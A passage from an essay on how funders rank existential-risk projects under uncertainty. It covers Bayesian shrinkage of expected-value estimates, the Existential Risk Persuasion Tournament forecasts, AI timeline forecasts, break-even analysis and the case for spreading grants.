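Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply a few guesses together and give to whichever charity has the highest result, without asking how reliable the guesses are. Someone who chose restaurants this way would prefer one with three five-star reviews to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

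The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by treating each beer as if it already had ten average reviews, with a score of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then raise a beer's score to only 3.97, while 100 raise it to 4.88. Karnofsky pointed out that the site never justifies the number ten, and he believed its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number. A charity evaluator has a harder job, because it doesn't know what the average charity achieves or which charities to include in the average.

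Karnofsky also used the correction to answer Pascal's mugging. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that one action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The corrected value is

X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth 0.1, and a claim of 100 is worth 0.01. Beyond a certain point, the mugger's promise is worth less as it gets larger.

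The forum post on asteroids replies to this argument, mainly objecting that the argument's conclusion comes from the choice of prior. A normal distribution makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10^22 times less likely than the mean, so it practically rules out extremely effective charities before any evidence is considered. The post also warns that an analyst who has already lowered an estimate for seeming too good would count the prior twice by lowering it again.

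An example from the post shows how much the prior matters. A donor thinks an invention has a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. A study gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the study's answer is 100, the expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the donor had started with a 1% chance that the invention was worth 100, and split the rest evenly between the other two values, the same result would have raised the expected value to 4.4.

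Karnofsky replied in the comments on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that he agreed with the title and always had. In his view, the adjustment defeats only existential risk charities that rely on the size of the stakes without a strong argument that they can make a difference.

The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest, and the remaining dispute matters mainly to donors choosing between existential risk and other causes. The value of the future is a common factor in estimates for existential risk projects, so it doesn't affect how they rank against each other. The claimed effects are also limited, because no project can reduce a risk by more than its total probability. A funder's estimates can still be wrong by several orders of magnitude within that limit, so shrinking them remains worthwhile.

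### How experts differ and how they have scored

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to get experts to agree about existential risk, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, debated them in groups and revised them.

The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed at the end, and they disagreed more about worse outcomes. The median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, and the median superforecaster put it at 4%. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converts the forecasts into yearly risks from new biological dangers. It estimates that the specialists expected 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters did and put the chance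 of extinction 140 times as high.

A factor of 140 is more than enough to change a ranking across risks. If the 100 basis points of pandemic risk in the sewage-testing estimate came from the specialists, the superforecasters' figure would be 0.7 basis points, and using it would reduce leverage from 0.18 basis points per $1 million to 0.0013. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed just as widely about AI.

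One might hope to settle the matter by seeing who predicts better. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions:

- Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.
- Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, in July 2025.
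- Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.
- Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.
- The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

People who did well on these questions were no more likely than others to give high or low estimates of existential risk, so a funder can't use the scores to decide which group to believe about extinction. The results support using a group's median instead of one person's estimate. More questions will resolve in 2030.

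### Forecasts of different events

Recent forecasts about AI seem to differ even more, but they don't all predict the same thing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts for the year were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the institute's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

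The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the group's forecasts slightly and clarified that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

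The mid-2028 forecast is about a single occupation and assumes no deliberate delay, while the 2050 forecast is about nearly all office work and assumes that AGI arrives this century. The 22 years between them therefore don't measure disagreement. Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the experts' even-odds date moves from 2050 to roughly 2057. Neither forecast gives a date for when AI will become dangerous, which is what a funder of safety work needs.

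Changing that date can reverse a ranking of slow and fast projects. Suppose $1 million could pay for safety tests on current AI models or for a programme that trains researchers. The tests are useful immediately but lose most of their value as models change, while the programme achieves nothing until the late 2030s. The table shows invented risk reductions in basis points, and its last two columns use probabilities from the two kinds of forecast. One of the three AI Futures forecasters gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, and the panel's experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century.

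| | If dangerous AI arrives before the late 2030s | If it arrives later | Expected, with an 80% chance of early arrival | Expected, with a 25% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.104 | 0.060 |
| Training programme | 0 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.225 |

The tests rank first if the chance of early arrival is above 68%; otherwise the training programme does. Forecasts can cross such a threshold quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A funder who re-ranked these projects after every update could cancel the training programme before anyone had completed it.

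### Break-even analysis

The 68% figure comes from a break-even analysis. The analyst works out the value of an uncertain input at which the decision would change, then asks whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower, instead of estimating the input directly.

Clancy used this method to ask whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists design deadlier viruses. Leaving extinction aside, he found that the benefits outweigh the harms unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or about 12 million at today's population. The tournament's forecasts were substantially lower, so a funder doesn't need to know which group was right.

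Extinction makes the answer much less clear. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the specialists' forecasts should oppose faster science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold would be about 14,000 years, assuming it is inversely proportional to the extinction risk. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament scores, which came out after his report, give little reason to prefer either group. Break-even analysis has still narrowed the argument to two inputs, the chance of extinction and the value of the future.

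The same method shows which decisions about sewage testing hold up even if its estimate is wrong. A project matches malaria nets at $3.5 billion per basis point, and sewage testing beats that threshold unless its estimate is more than 630 times too high. Even the 35-fold inflation of a winner among ten would not change that result. But sewage testing loses its lead over AI research if its estimate is only 20% too high.

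### Testing the order

Break-even analysis varies one input at a time, and several may be wrong together. A funder can test the order by recalculating it under each combination of the disputed assumptions. Here is the project that ranks first when sewage testing competes with the safety tests and the training programme:

| | Dangerous AI probably arrives early (80%) | Dangerous AI probably arrives late (25% early) |
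|---|---|---|
| Specialists' pandemic risk | Sewage testing | Training programme |
| Superforecasters' pandemic risk | Safety tests | Training programme |

The table holds the AI risk constant, although someone who thinks pandemics are very unlikely to cause extinction may think the same about AI. It shows that the funder's choice depends on both disputes, and that better data on how quickly the sites detect a virus would not settle that choice.

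Choosing a project takes more than counting the combinations in which it comes first, because it may lead by a little in some and trail by a lot in others. If the four combinations are equally likely, the average reductions are 0.14 basis points for the training programme, 0.09 for sewage testing and 0.08 for the safety tests. The effect is the right quantity to average here, as it is with costs per basis point.

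To test the effect of random errors separately, suppose again that true values have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A project that looks ten times better than another is then really better only 62% of the time, and one that looks 100 times better only 74% of the time. A ranked list would be less misleading if it included these probabilities.

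### Spreading the money

Funders who don't trust a ranking often divide their money among several projects. Investors do this to avoid large losses, but that reason is weaker for existential risk. Suppose ten projects each cost $1 million and have a 10% chance of removing 2 basis points of risk. With constant returns, putting all $10 million into one project would give a 10% chance of removing 20 basis points and a 90% chance of removing nothing. Spreading the money over all ten lowers the chance of removing nothing to 35%, if the projects succeed or fail independently. But both plans remove 2 basis points on average, so humanity is equally likely to survive under either.

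Hedging between forecasts can make survival less likely. If the two forecasts of when dangerous AI arrives are equally credible, spending $1 million on the training programme removes 0.14 basis points of existential risk on average, while splitting the money evenly between the programme and the safety tests removes 0.11. The split removes more if AI probably arrives early (0.08 instead of 0.06), but this gain is smaller than its loss under the other forecast.

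Diminishing returns are a better reason to divide money among projects, and dividing it loses less of the expected benefit when the evidence is poor. With the same distribution of true values as before, a funder who knew the exact value of ten projects would lose nearly 40% of the expected benefit by dividing the money among the top three instead of funding the best. If the estimates have errors of a factor of ten, the loss is only about 20%, because the top-ranked project is probably not much better than the next two. Even slightly diminishing returns could make up for a loss of that size.

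A funder can also start with small grants to many projects and concentrate the money once there are some results. Suppose pilots for all ten projects cost a tenth of the budget and cut the error from a factor of ten to a factor of two. The top-ranked project is then typically 4.6 times as good as a typical one, instead of 2.2 times, so the remaining nine-tenths of the budget achieves almost twice as much as the whole budget would have without the pilots. But real pilots test only the intermediate steps and leave the rest of the chain as uncertain as before. If they removed only half the variance in the error, the gain would shrink to about 13%.
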